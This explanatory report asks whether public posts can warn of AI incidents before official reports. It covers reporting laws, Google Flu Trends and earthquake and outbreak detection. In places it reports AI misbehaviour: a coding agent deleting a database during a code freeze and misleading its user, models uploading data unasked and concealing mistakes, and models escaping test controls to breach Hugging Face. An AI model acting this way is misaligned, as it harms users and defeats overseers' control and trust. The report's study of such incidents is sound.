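# Can public online discourse give early warning of AI incidents and capability jumps?

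## What would count as early warning of an AI incident or a capability jump?

When an AI system fails, is misused or becomes more capable than outsiders expected, social media posts, forum threads, wikis and news reports sometimes show it before the responsible company or a government says anything. One small, well-dated case is from July 2025. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was trying out Replit's coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software on a user's instructions. On July 18, he posted on X that the agent had deleted "our entire database" (reproduced in SFist, 2025). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on X in a post that NDTV dates to July 20, which began "We saw Jason's post" and called the deletion unacceptable.

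According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the running system. The agent also misled Lemkin with replies that restoring the earlier state would not work, but he then recovered the data by hand. Masad announced new safeguards, including automatic separation between the database developers experiment on and the one customers depend on.

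### Trace, recognition and official report

A *public trace* is any publicly readable text or image that records an event, whether or not anyone has noticed it. *Recognition* is the moment when someone outside the responsible organisation understands what a trace shows. The *official report* is the first statement about the event by the responsible company, a regulator or another public authority. *Lead time* is the time from recognition to the official report. The longest possible lead time is the time from the first public trace to the official report.

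In the Replit case, trace and recognition coincided because the victim wrote the post and knew what had happened. The lead time and the possible lead were both about two days. When a machine leaves the trace, recognition can come much later. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes two occasions, in October and January, when OpenAI's models uploaded data and a task image to public file-hosting services without asking the user. OpenAI disclosed this on September 16, 2026, so the possible lead on the October upload was about eleven months, if the file stayed readable. Fried and Sabin mention nobody outside OpenAI who had recognised either upload, and a stranger who found the image would have had little reason to suspect that an AI system had put it there.

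A warning can help prevent an accident only if someone acts on it. Masad, for example, promised safeguards that came too late for Lemkin but could protect other customers. Lead time doesn't measure whether anyone acts, so a long lead time alone doesn't show that a warning was useful.

It also matters whether a warning involves detection, nowcasting or forecasting. *Detection* means finding out whether a particular event has happened. *Nowcasting* means estimating the present value of a quantity whose official figure arrives late, such as the number of databases that coding agents damaged this month. *Forecasting* means predicting a future event. Lemkin's post let people detect one deletion by Replit's agent. They couldn't tell from it how often the agent did such things, because nobody could see how many customers had used it without trouble. But detecting one event can help people forecast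 the next, and the post gave other customers some reason to expect the same fault.

Each task needs its own check. One reliable document can settle whether an event took place, but estimating a rate requires both a count of harms and a measure of *exposure*, meaning how much people use the system. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) propose that analysts fix four things before they count anything: who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count, and over what period. For a case like Lemkin's, analysts might ask how many of the companies that let a coding agent change a live database lose data each quarter. However many posts they collect, they can't answer that without estimating how many such companies there are.

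### Incidents, hazards and jumps

Many governments draw on definitions from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, the OECD calls an event an *AI incident* if the development, use or failure of an AI system led to harm, and a *hazard* if harm is only plausible. Several of the behaviours that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 look more like hazards. For instance, one model's outputs during training concealed mistakes and supplied invented historical data, but Fried and Sabin do not report that anyone was harmed.

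The line is harder to draw on the day of the event. The OECD runs a monitor that classifies events from news reports. Its entry on Replit, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), classifies the case as an incident because it harmed property and business operations. The entry's text, which is labelled "AI generated", also describes permanent data loss, but Fortune's account of the recovery contradicts that. The deletion and disruption were real, so the incident classification probably still holds, but anyone measuring severity from the first accounts would have overestimated it.

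A *capability jump* is a rise in what AI systems can do that is clearly larger or earlier than the previous trend implied. A new record is not enough, because steady improvement regularly produces new records. Suppose the best score on a test has risen by 4 points every half-year, with actual scores usually within about 2 points of that trend. A model that gains 5 points in the next half-year sets a record but is within the usual scatter. A gain of 20 points would be 16 points above the trend, eight times the usual scatter, and would reach a level expected two years later. The size of a jump can therefore be measured as (*y* − *ŷ*)/*s*, where *y* is the new score, *ŷ* is the score predicted from the earlier trend and *s* is the usual scatter.

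That calculation is reliable only if the trend is. Someone who fits a straight line to accelerating progress will repeatedly mistake the acceleration for jumps. A test on which models already score 97% has too little room left to show a jump. Someone who watches a hundred tests and reports only the most surprising result will find an apparent jump in most months. A forecaster who claims to have foreseen a jump should therefore have named the test and the trend beforehand.

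### Precision, recall and base rates

Most public discussion of AI describes no incident, so even an accurate filter can return mostly false alarms. Suppose people write 100,000 posts about AI systems in a day, and ten describe real incidents. A filter that catches 95% of those ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 9 or 10 real reports and about 1,000 false alarms.

*Recall*, the share of real events that raise an alarm, is 95%. *Precision*, the share of alarms that are real, is 9.5 out of roughly 1,009, or just under 1%. If *r* is recall, *f* the share of harmless posts that the filter flags and *b* the base rate (here one post in 10,000), then

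precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

When *b* is tiny, false alarms make up most of the denominator even if *f* looks small. Overall accuracy hides this, because a filter that never flagged anything would still classify 99.99% of the posts correctly. In the table, only one thing changes at a time.

| Change to the example | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
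| Filter wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless posts, not 1% | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |
| A second filter of equal quality checks the flagged posts | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 1,000 of the 100,000 posts describe real incidents | 950 | 990 | 49% |

A second filter would probably help less than calculated, because the calculation assumes that the two filters make unrelated mistakes. In practice, a joke or an invented screenshot that gets past one has a fair chance of getting past the other. In the last row, the filter becomes trustworthy because a large share of posts already concern real incidents, but by then the trouble is common knowledge and a warning is least useful.

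Counting events is also different from counting posts. A filter with 95% recall has a 5% chance of missing a failure that only one user describes, but it will almost certainly catch at least one post if ten people describe the failure independently. False alarms can also be repetitive, since a thousand of them may be copies of one popular joke. Grouping posts by the event they describe saves staff a lot of repeated work.

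Whether 1% precision is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. At two minutes a post, checking 1,009 posts takes about 34 hours, the daily work of four or five people. A government institute might accept that workload to catch a dangerous failure early, but 1% precision would be unacceptable if each alarm led to a public accusation against a company.

### The official reports that a warning would have to beat

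Measuring lead time requires an end point, and the law provides few. Mengesha and colleagues describe two reporting duties in the European Union's AI Act. Article 73 requires providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in medical devices or hiring, to report serious incidents to national authorities. Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to report to the EU's AI Office. As adopted in 2024, Article 73 allows at most 15 days after the provider becomes aware of a serious incident, 10 days for a death, and two days for the most serious disruptions of critical infrastructure. Neither article requires the authorities to publish the reports they receive.

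Much of this is not yet in effect. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for systems built into already regulated products to August 2, 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The law firm Pinsent Masons counts incident reporting among the postponed high-risk rules. Orrick lists no such delay for makers of general-purpose models. A code of practice adds reporting deadlines for these companies, covering security breaches and serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* describes a case that does not fit either category cleanly, in which OpenAI's agents filled a German wiki with their own text.

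California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026 (CalMatters, 2025). It applies to large "frontier" developers, the few companies that train the most powerful models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and sooner if people face an imminent risk of death or injury. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists what counts: tampering with or stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), if death or bodily injury results; a loss of control with the same result; and harm from a catastrophic risk. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Members of the public may also submit reports, but they receive little information in return. Under the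 statute, whose text CounselStack reproduces, the Office reports to the Legislature and the Governor and leaves out anything that would compromise trade secrets or cybersecurity.

The law's first year showed how high that threshold is. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped their controls and broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A state official told a hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The public learned the details from OpenAI and a group of outside investigators. OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). *Trust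 but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study of how to put SB 53 into practice, likewise concludes that California must make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which applies from 2027, also covers only a handful of frontier developers. According to Mengesha and colleagues, it covers only catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and losses of control, and doesn't require anyone to tell the public. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 gave developers 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it had occurred. Illinois has since enacted its own incident reporting requirements, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

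Only one of these channels was built for public reading, and it is voluntary. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on September 16, 2026, commits the company to disclose cases of misalignment. According to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*, the company uses the term for behaviour such as acting without authorisation, coordinating with other models or evading oversight. A case does not have to involve injury, and any employee may flag one. The safety and alignment teams then decide how much investigation it needs. Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI will publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, usually ones that involve other organisations, take longer, and legal or security obligations can delay the details of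 any report. Employees whose colleagues overrule them can appeal to senior leadership. OpenAI is still judging its own conduct, and no regulator enforces the deadlines.

Lemkin's two days would have been shorter than nearly all of these limits. But the American laws would not have required a report on the Replit deletion, which hurt nobody and caused far less than a billion dollars in damage, and OpenAI's framework binds only OpenAI. Most everyday failures get no official report, so their lead time has no end point. A study that averages lead times over officially confirmed cases therefore leaves out the events for which public talk was the only source. Confidential reporting complicates the measure further, because a regulator may learn of an incident on day 15 and the public only months later. A post on day 30 could then be early for the public but too late to warn the regulator, who has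 the power to intervene.

Reporting periods also start late. California's 15 days run from discovery, so a company that has not noticed a failure does not yet have to report it. A user's complaint may alert the company and start the 15 days.

Official reporting sets an even lower bar for early warning of capability jumps, because none of these incident duties covers a sudden rise in ability that has harmed nobody. The closest requirement is another provision of SB 53, quoted on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. It has large developers send the Office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Those summaries go to the state, while the public usually has to wait until the company chooses to make an announcement.

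### Two opposed expectations

Users might be expected to see failures first, because a laboratory can test a model for months and still see only a small part of what millions of people will ask of it. Sheahan (2026), writing from inside OpenAI, argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some failures appear only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use, and that users' responses help researchers find them. Lemkin is a good example of such a user. But Sheahan's argument does not show that the *public* will learn first, because OpenAI can study conversations that outsiders never see. If users complain mainly inside the chat window, only the company gets the early warning.

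Public talk may instead measure attention. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count of incidents combines how much people use a system, how often each use does harm, and how likely anyone is to notice and report the harm. Suppose people use a system 10 million times a month, it fails once in every 10,000 uses, and users write posts about 2% of failures. That gives 1,000 failures and 20 posts. If a newspaper story then prompts users to write posts about 10% of failures, the count rises to 100 even though the system fails as often as before. The count may also stay the same while failures double, if users lose interest in the subject.

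If observers see failures first, dated posts should precede official reports and independent records should confirm them, for obscure failures as well as famous ones. If attention drives the discussion, the volume of posts should follow news coverage up and down, whatever the systems are doing. The second result would undermine nowcasting far more than detection, because one post with a genuine screenshot can establish that a database has been lost, even if the number of such posts is almost no help in estimating how many databases are being lost.

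## Why did Google Flu Trends fail, and what was learned from it?

Google Flu Trends (GFT) was a long public test of nowcasting from online behaviour. From November 2008 to August 2015, this free service estimated flu levels in the United States from Google searches. Search queries aren't public traces, because only Google can read them, but they share a weakness with posts, since a worried healthy person can produce one as easily as a sick person. Unlike most kinds of AI incident, flu has an official weekly figure, so GFT's errors are on record for each week.

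### How the system worked

The official flu figure comes from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Each week, clinics and hospitals in its network report the share of their patients who had *influenza-like illness*, a fever with a cough or sore throat. The network had some 2,700 centres and recorded about 30 million visits a year, according to *When Google got flu wrong*, a 2013 news article in *Nature*. Its reports took one to two weeks to appear. In *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) set out to estimate the same percentage with a delay of about one day.

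The researchers took the 50 million most common queries in the United States between 2003 and 2008 and calculated each query's weekly share of all searches. They then tested how closely each query alone could reproduce the CDC's percentages in each of nine regions, which required fitting 450 million small models. They ranked the queries by their average correlation with the official figures, added up different numbers of the highest-ranked ones, and checked the sums against weeks they had held back. The best sum contained 45 queries, most of them about symptoms, remedies and complications of flu. Further down the list were queries about high school basketball, whose season coincides with flu season. Accuracy dropped steeply once the sum included the 81st query, "oscar nominations".

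The final model had a single input, the combined share of those 45 queries:

logit(*I*(*t*)) = *α* · logit(*Q*(*t*)) + *ε*

Here *I*(*t*) is the share of doctor visits in week *t* for flu-like illness, *Q*(*t*) is the share of searches that belong to the 45 queries, and *ε* is the error. The logit of a share *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the logarithm of its odds. If *α* were 1, doubling the odds that a search was about flu would double the estimated odds that a visit was for flu-like illness. The researchers calculated one *α* for all nine regions from 1,152 data points, 128 weeks in each region. For 42 later weeks not used to fit the model, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's and were available one to two weeks sooner.

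Ginsberg and colleagues warned that panic among healthy people could inflate GFT's estimates and that the recall of a popular cold remedy could set off a false alert. They also wrote that GFT wasn't meant to replace traditional surveillance.

### Wrong in both directions

In spring 2009, a new flu virus, H1N1, reached the United States, and GFT hardly registered it. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) measured each epidemic by adding up how far the share of medical visits that were for flu-like illness rose each week above its usual level for the time of year. For the first H1N1 wave, the official total was 10.3 percentage points and GFT's was 0.3. In New York City, where the wave was much bigger, the totals were 55.5 and 1.3.

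That September, Google introduced a second model, fitted partly to data from the pandemic's first months, and replaced the old estimates on its website with recalculated ones. The recalculated total for the spring wave was 9.7. A later visitor would have seen a curve that followed the wave closely, although the live service had missed it.

The second model overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 21, 2011, to September 1, 2013, according to a 2014 article in *Science* by David Lazer and colleagues. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, call that article the most comprehensive study of GFT's errors in the United States. In early 2013, *Nature* reported that GFT's figure was more than double the CDC's. Olson and colleagues put GFT's total for the whole 2012–13 season at 2.7 times the official one.

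*Google Disease Trends* (Copeland, Romano and colleagues, 2013), a review by Google staff, describes the start and peak of the flu season as GFT's main targets and the season's size as generally secondary. In 2012–13 GFT missed those targets too, putting the national start of the season eight weeks too early and the peak three weeks too late.

Correlation did not reveal these errors because it measures whether two curves rise and fall together, regardless of their height. A model that doubled every official figure would correlate perfectly with the official series. Olson and colleagues calculated an R² (the square of the correlation) of 0.91 for the wave that GFT missed and 0.90 for the season it exaggerated. The measure was also sensitive to the choice of weeks. In *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011) found a correlation of just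 0.29 for the same spring wave, using a period that started in late March and left out two weeks of intense media attention.

### Causes, proven and suspected

The miss in 2009 has the clearest explanation. The 1,152 data points covered only four winters, the same ones in each of nine regions, and Ginsberg and colleagues had left out the weeks outside the flu season because the CDC supplied no figures for them. The procedure favored any query that peaked in winter, whether or not flu was the reason. With 50 million candidate queries, some were certain to match by coincidence. If only one irrelevant query in 100,000 followed the winter curve, there would be 500 of them.

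Cook and colleagues, from Google and the CDC, then showed which part of the model failed. Queries about flu complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia, or their symptoms, had made up 48% of the first model's search volume. During the pandemic, people made these searches much less often than expected from the official flu level. Over the same months, the query "symptoms of flu" continued to follow the CDC's figures closely. This change in the mix of searches is demonstrated, but the reasons for it are inferred: people may search differently when they fall ill in spring, and mildly ill people went to the doctor more readily in the first weeks of the pandemic. Queries for "swine flu" surged, but Google had left them out of both models because they had no history of following flu levels.

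The evidence that Google should have recalibrated the model is also strong. Google later admitted that it had skipped updates because the 2009 model seemed to be performing well, according to InformationWeek's *How Google Flu Trends Blew It*, although Cook and colleagues had written that Google updated its models every year. Lazer and colleagues found that one week's error predicted the next week's, and that the errors varied with the time of year. Because the errors were this regular, anyone could have removed much of them by comparing GFT with the CDC's latest figures. Kandula and Shaman did this retrospectively and reduced the mean squared error for 2012–13 from 5.753 to 0.617.

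Lampos, Miller and colleagues (2015) had access to the original query data, and two of them worked on Google's Flu Trends team. In *Advances in nowcasting influenza-like illness rates using search query logs*, they rebuilt GFT's method and retrained it before each season. The retrained version's average error was 9.5% in 2012–13, the season that ruined GFT's reputation, but 33.1% in 2011–12. Over 21 weeks of the 2011–12 season, the query "rsv", the abbreviation for a different respiratory virus, accounted for 24.5% of the signal, more than "flu symptoms". Because the model added all its queries into one number, retraining it once a year couldn't stop a query about another illness from distorting the estimate.

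Google attributed the overestimates to news coverage. Copeland and colleagues acknowledged them, and a colleague quoted by eWeek said that heightened media coverage had led to more flu-related searches in early 2013 than ever before. According to InformationWeek, Google's filters assumed that a surge in searches driven by media coverage would last between three days and a week, but it lasted for months. News coverage probably did enlarge the error that winter, but it can't explain why GFT had been too high since August 2011. Earlier scares over bird flu and swine flu also had not produced a lasting overestimate.

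Lazer and colleagues suspected that changes to Google's search engine had contributed to the errors in Google Flu Trends (GFT). In June 2011, Google reported that it had begun suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever or cough. Both changes could have led people without flu to make more flu searches. Searches for flu treatments and for how to tell a cold from flu correlated closely with GFT's errors. This evidence is circumstantial, because outsiders didn't know the full list of queries and couldn't compare users who saw the suggestions with users who didn't. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (2014) therefore concludes only that Google's modifications were likely responsible "at least in part" for the errors.

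### Last week's figure as a rival

A *persistence baseline*, about the simplest forecast possible, assumes that the present is like the latest week on record. A month after the *Nature* paper, Sharad Goel, a researcher at Yahoo, tried a slightly more refined version. In *The Future is Yesterday* (Goel, 2009), he reported that the two most recent official figures predicted the next one a little better than that week's searches did. Combining searches with official figures was slightly better still. Another of his posts, *What Can Search Predict?*, compares this with the weather in Cold Bay, Alaska, where a forecaster who predicts clouds every day is right 97% of the time because the town has only ten sunny days a year.

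Flu levels change slowly enough that last week's official figure is a good estimate of this week's. *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (Yang, Santillana and Kou, 2015) reports a correlation of 0.96 between the two in national data from 2009 to 2015. A correlation of 0.97 for search queries is less impressive by comparison.

In the comparison that did GFT the most damage, Lazer and colleagues found that its mean absolute error was 0.486, while a projection from the CDC's delayed figures and the usual course of the season, without any search data, had an error of 0.311. Even official data three weeks old beat GFT. Combining GFT with the CDC data and correcting for GFT's recent errors reduced the error to 0.232. Lampos and colleagues, using Google's own data, also found that the rebuilt GFT was less accurate, with an average error of 20.4%, compared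 with 14.3% for a projection from two-week-old official figures.

Kandula and Shaman partly defend GFT. The CDC revises its figures for weeks as late reports come in, and most earlier studies had compared GFT with projections based on final figures that weren't yet available. Using only the figures available at the time, and leaving out 2012–13, they found a mean squared error of 0.382 for GFT and 0.301 for projections from the official data. GFT was still less accurate, but by much less than its reputation suggests. Correcting GFT with recent official figures reduced its error to 0.215, below that of the projections. But in 2012–13, even the corrected version had a higher error (0.617) than projections from the official data alone (0.431).

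### ARGO

Santillana (2014) had proposed a model that chose its queries automatically and updated itself with each weekly CDC report. Yang and colleagues developed that idea into ARGO, short for "AutoRegression with GOogle search data":

*y*ₜ = *μ* + Σⱼ *α*ⱼ*y*ₜ₋ⱼ + Σᵢ *β*ᵢ*X*ᵢₜ + *ε*ₜ

In ARGO, this week's flu level (*y*, the logit of the CDC's percentage) equals a constant *μ*, plus a weighted sum of the official levels in each of the past 52 weeks, plus a weighted sum of this week's search volumes for 100 queries (*X*, the logarithm of each query's frequency), plus an error. ARGO gives each query and each past week its own weight, whereas GFT had one weight for all its queries together.

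Every week, ARGO recalculates all its weights from the latest 104 weeks of data. Ordinary regression would fail because there are 153 unknowns and only 104 observations. Yang and colleagues therefore chose the weights that minimise the squared errors plus a penalty, *λ*(Σ|*α*ⱼ| + Σ|*β*ᵢ|), which grows with the size of the weights and pushes most of them to exactly zero. In an average week, only 14 of the 100 queries had any weight. Irrelevant queries in the initial pool, such as "basketball standings", mostly got none.

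The table gives the root mean squared errors that Yang and colleagues report, as multiples of the error from repeating the previous week's official figure. The baseline error was 0.348 percentage points over the whole period. A value below 1 means the method was more accurate than this baseline. Root mean squared error gives extra weight to large misses.

| Method | March 2009 to July 2015 | 2009 pandemic | 2012–13 | 2014–15 |
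|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GFT | 2.216 | 0.773 | 4.451 | 0.700 |
| Last three official figures | 0.957 | 0.813 | 1.191 | 0.928 |
| Last three official figures plus GFT | 0.912 | 0.580 | 1.279 | 0.906 |
| ARGO | 0.608 | 0.640 | 0.687 | 0.438 |

GFT probably did well for 2009 partly because Google had built the second model partly from that period's data. The 2012–13 column shows that mixing a bad signal with a good one can do harm, since adding GFT made the official projection worse. ARGO could use that winter's searches because it could give individual queries less weight, but it still missed the season's peak by a week.

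ARGO's estimate was also too low when H1N1 arrived in 2009, because data from earlier seasons pulled it down. The error was corrected a week later, as the model gave less weight to past flu levels and more to searches. Past official data therefore helps least at the start of something new. Yang and colleagues ran these tests on past data, though they gave the model only what was available at each date. They also warned that any abrupt change to Google's search engine would affect ARGO.

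Other researchers found similar gains. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* reports that adding GFT to past official figures reduced the average error on new data by 16–53%, depending on how much history the model learned from. Public posts are a closer parallel to AI incidents than searches are, and *Twitter improves influenza forecasting* reports that using them reduced error by 17–30% compared with past official figures alone. Lampos and colleagues reduced the error to 7.3% with a more flexible search model and official figures two weeks old. Kandula and Shaman found that corrected GFT reduced the squared error of forecasts one to four weeks ahead from 0.761 to 0.605, and that their own search-based estimates had no large errors in the unusually long outbreaks of 2017–18 and 2018–19. All of this work predates COVID-19, which changed what people searched for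 when they had a cough and how readily they saw a doctor.

### What the official figure contributed

Search data added value only while reliable figures kept arriving later to correct it, though the corrections didn't have to be weekly. One search-only model by Lampos and colleagues, retrained each season, had an average error of 10.8%, lower than that of a projection from two-week-old official data. But like GFT, it relied on CDC data to choose and weight its search queries. Without CDC data, nobody could have built GFT or known that it was wrong.

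The value of search data also depended on how late the official figures were. In tests by Lampos and colleagues, official figures improved the search-based estimates if they were no more than four or five weeks old, while projections from official figures alone became unreliable from about three weeks. Searches were therefore most useful when official data were late but still available. This limits the hope, which Goel shared, that search data would help most in countries with weak health systems. *Improved Real-Time Influenza Surveillance*, which extended ARGO to eight Latin American countries, calibrated it separately on each country's own flu reports. Olson and colleagues also point out that New York City's emergency departments supplied their own counts within about a day, as fast as GFT and more accurately, without using search data.

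### How much of this applies to AI incidents

GFT failed at nowcasting, so its record is weak evidence against using posts to detect single events, such as the deletion Lemkin reported. Outbreak detection from news and social media is the better precedent for that task.

Estimating how *often* AI systems fail is harder than the problem Google had. If 2% of the visits in the CDC's network were for flu-like illness, the network counted about 11,500 of them a week, and chance would move that number by only about 1%. If reliable investigators confirmed four AI incidents of a certain kind each month, chance would move that count by about 50%, and they would need 25 months to collect the 100 cases that bring the uncertainty down to 10%. By then, companies would have replaced those AI systems several times. ARGO's two-year window works because flu and people's search habits change more slowly than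 AI systems do.

AI incidents are also more varied than flu outbreaks. Flu returns each winter with much the same symptoms, but reports of a deleted database share almost no vocabulary with reports of a wiki that AI agents have filled with text. A monitor that uses terms chosen from last year's failures could miss a new kind of failure, because past data can't show which words people will use for it. GFT lacked the term "swine flu" for the same reason.

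The greatest difference between tracking flu and tracking AI incidents is that AI incidents have no official count like the CDC's flu figures. Companies make many of their legally required reports in confidence, and public databases of AI incidents rely mostly on news coverage. A model trained on such a database to interpret users' posts might learn to predict next month's news coverage rather than incidents. Its estimates could then drift, as those of Google Flu Trends did, with no official count to reveal the error.

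Some of these tests also apply to online discourse about AI. Someone who claims to measure a rise in complaints about coding agents should show that their estimates, made using only the data available at the time, are more accurate than repeating last month's number. They should also report how far off the estimates were and whether they moved in the right direction. For rare events, repeating the last value mostly means predicting that nothing will happen, so precision and recall are better measures.

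The repair could also work for narrow categories of failure that are common enough to count. If companies that sell coding agents published how many customer databases they restored each month after an agent's mistake, researchers could calibrate users' posts against that number, even if it arrived several weeks late.

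## When has public text revealed other kinds of events before official reports?

Google Flu Trends estimated the level of flu activity, but other researchers have used public text to detect or forecast individual events. They could check their results against independent records in four fields: earthquakes, disease outbreaks, civil unrest and drug side effects. Posts revealed earthquakes within about a minute, but they were no better than chance at revealing drug side effects.

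### Earthquakes

Sakaki, Okazaki and Matsuo, in *Earthquake Shakes Twitter Users* (2010), treated every Twitter user in Japan as a noisy sensor that might be asleep or busy. Their system searched Twitter every three seconds for words meaning "earthquake" and "shaking", then used a classifier to separate posts by people who had just felt a tremor from posts about things like earthquake conferences or shaking hands. For posts containing "earthquake", the classifier worked as well with only the post's length and the word's position as with the full set of features, probably because startled people write very short posts.

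About 35% of the posts that the classifier accepted were still wrong. If such mistakes are independent of one another, the chance that *n* accepted posts are all mistaken is 0.35ⁿ, which gives

P(earthquake) = 1 − 0.35ⁿ.

The probability of an earthquake is 88% given two posts and 96% given three. The system raised an alarm when the probability exceeded 95%, so three posts were enough.

That calculation doesn't hold if people copy each other, because a hundred copies are no better evidence than one original. So Sakaki and colleagues checked how often users posted about an event soon after someone they followed did. They found very little of this for earthquakes and typhoons, but a lot for the release of a new Nintendo game.

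Over two months from August 2009, the Twitter-based system detected 24 of the 25 earthquakes that were strong enough for most people indoors to feel, and 70 of 78 when weaker ones were included. It usually sent e-mail alerts within a minute, while the Japan Meteorological Agency's broadcast announcements took six minutes on average. Even when a tremor in the sea between Kyushu and Shikoku produced only three posts in ten minutes, the system sent an alert after 34 seconds. But the comparison with broadcasts overstates Twitter's advantage. Since 2007 the agency has also run an automatic warning service that detects an earthquake's first, faster waves and sends alerts immediately, whereas Twitter users have to feel the shaking before they can write about it. The published results list the earthquakes the system detected and missed, but don't include false alarms.

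The US Geological Survey (USGS) did count false alarms when it tested a simpler detector that covered the whole world. Earle, Bowden and Guy (2011), in *Twitter earthquake detection*, counted posts that contained "earthquake" or one of four equivalents, such as the Indonesian "gempa". They discarded posts with links, replies and reposts, which usually come from people discussing an earthquake somewhere else. The detector then applied a formula that seismologists use to find the start of a tremor in a noisy recording:

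*C*(*t*) = STA / (*m* · LTA + *b*)

STA, the short-term average, is the number of posts per minute over the past minute. LTA, the long-term average, is the same rate over the hour before that. The detector raised an alarm when *C* exceeded 1. Constant chatter about earthquakes made it harder to trigger. At the moderate setting, where *m* was 4 and *b* was 10, an alarm took more than 10 posts a minute after a silent hour and more than 30 after an hour averaging 5 posts a minute.

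In data from August to November 2009, the moderate setting found 48 confirmed earthquakes and three possible ones, with two false alarms. One false alarm came from an earthquake drill in California and the other from the sonic boom of a landing space shuttle. A more sensitive setting found 61 confirmed earthquakes but gave 75 false alarms. Earle and colleagues chose the settings using the same data they tested them on, so a live system would probably have made more mistakes.

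About three-quarters of the detections came within two minutes. The USGS took 2 to 20 minutes to publish an earthquake's location and magnitude, depending on how many instruments were nearby. After the magnitude 9.0 earthquake off Japan in 2011, USGS instruments gave a first location after 3.8 minutes but no magnitude. By then, people were already posting from all over the island of Honshu. According to Live Science, the posts led the USGS to call in more staff.

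The USGS catalogue for the test period lists 5,175 earthquakes, which puts the detector's recall below 1%. Most of the earthquakes it missed were too weak or too remote for anyone to feel. Recall can therefore be 96% or below 1%, depending on whether the ground truth contains only the events people notice or all events. The detector also missed one disaster, the Samoa earthquake of September 2009. Earle and colleagues collected no immediate posts from Samoa, and the number of posts elsewhere rose only gradually as the news spread. They had designed the detector to ignore gradual increases, because a monitor that reacts to news coverage can't detect an event before the news reports it.

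### Outbreaks

The first public warnings of COVID-19 outside China came from services that look for reports of unusual illness. HealthMap, at Boston Children's Hospital, automatically scans news and social media, while ProMED is an e-mail network of health professionals with human editors. HealthMap sent its alert at 11:12 pm on December 30, 2019, and ProMED followed about half an hour later, according to The Next Web's *AI sent first coronavirus alert but underestimated the danger* (2020), which draws on a timeline by two Associated Press reporters.

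HealthMap's automated system sent its alert first, but it rated the seriousness of the cases at three out of five, and HealthMap's own researchers took days to recognise the danger. The Next Web also reports that Marjorie Pollack, ProMED's deputy editor, had noticed the signs four hours before HealthMap's alert, after someone e-mailed her about a Chinese social media post that discussed a Wuhan health agency's notice of "unexplained pneumonia". Her team investigated before sending out a fuller warning.

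The post passed on an official notice, so it put the public ahead of agencies elsewhere but not ahead of the authorities in Wuhan. The Hoover Institution's *National Security Task Force May 2021 Report* (2021) counts three public alerts on December 30 and 31 and places them a week before the CDC's first report and ten days before that of the World Health Organization (WHO). The lead over the WHO was shorter than ten days, because the WHO published a notice about the cases on January 5.

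The alerts don't count as three independent confirmations. The Canadian company BlueDot sent its alert after its system found a Chinese business paper's report of 27 cases, according to CBS News' *The computer algorithm that was among the first to detect the coronavirus*. BlueDot and the WHO also use ProMED's reports, according to *Can AI flag disease outbreaks faster than humans?*

Once the disease was spreading, researchers could also look for signs of it in the volume of searches and posts. *Internet-based Surveillance Systems and Infectious Diseases Prediction*, a review, cites Chinese studies in which searches preceded confirmed cases by 19.8 days on average, and in which searches and posts on the microblog Weibo both preceded them by 3 to 16 days. Researchers calculated these possible lead times afterwards.

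Kogan, Clemente and colleagues (2021), in *An early warning approach to monitor COVID-19 activity with multiple digital traces*, combined several signals for each US state, among them Twitter posts, Google searches, doctors' searches in a medical reference work and readings from internet-connected thermometers. Every day, they fitted an exponential curve to the last 14 days of each signal and calculated the probability *p* that it was not growing. A value below 0.05 counted as an upward trend. They then combined the signals with a harmonic mean:

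*p*(combined) = *n* / (1/*p*₁ + 1/*p*₂ + … + 1/*p*ₙ)

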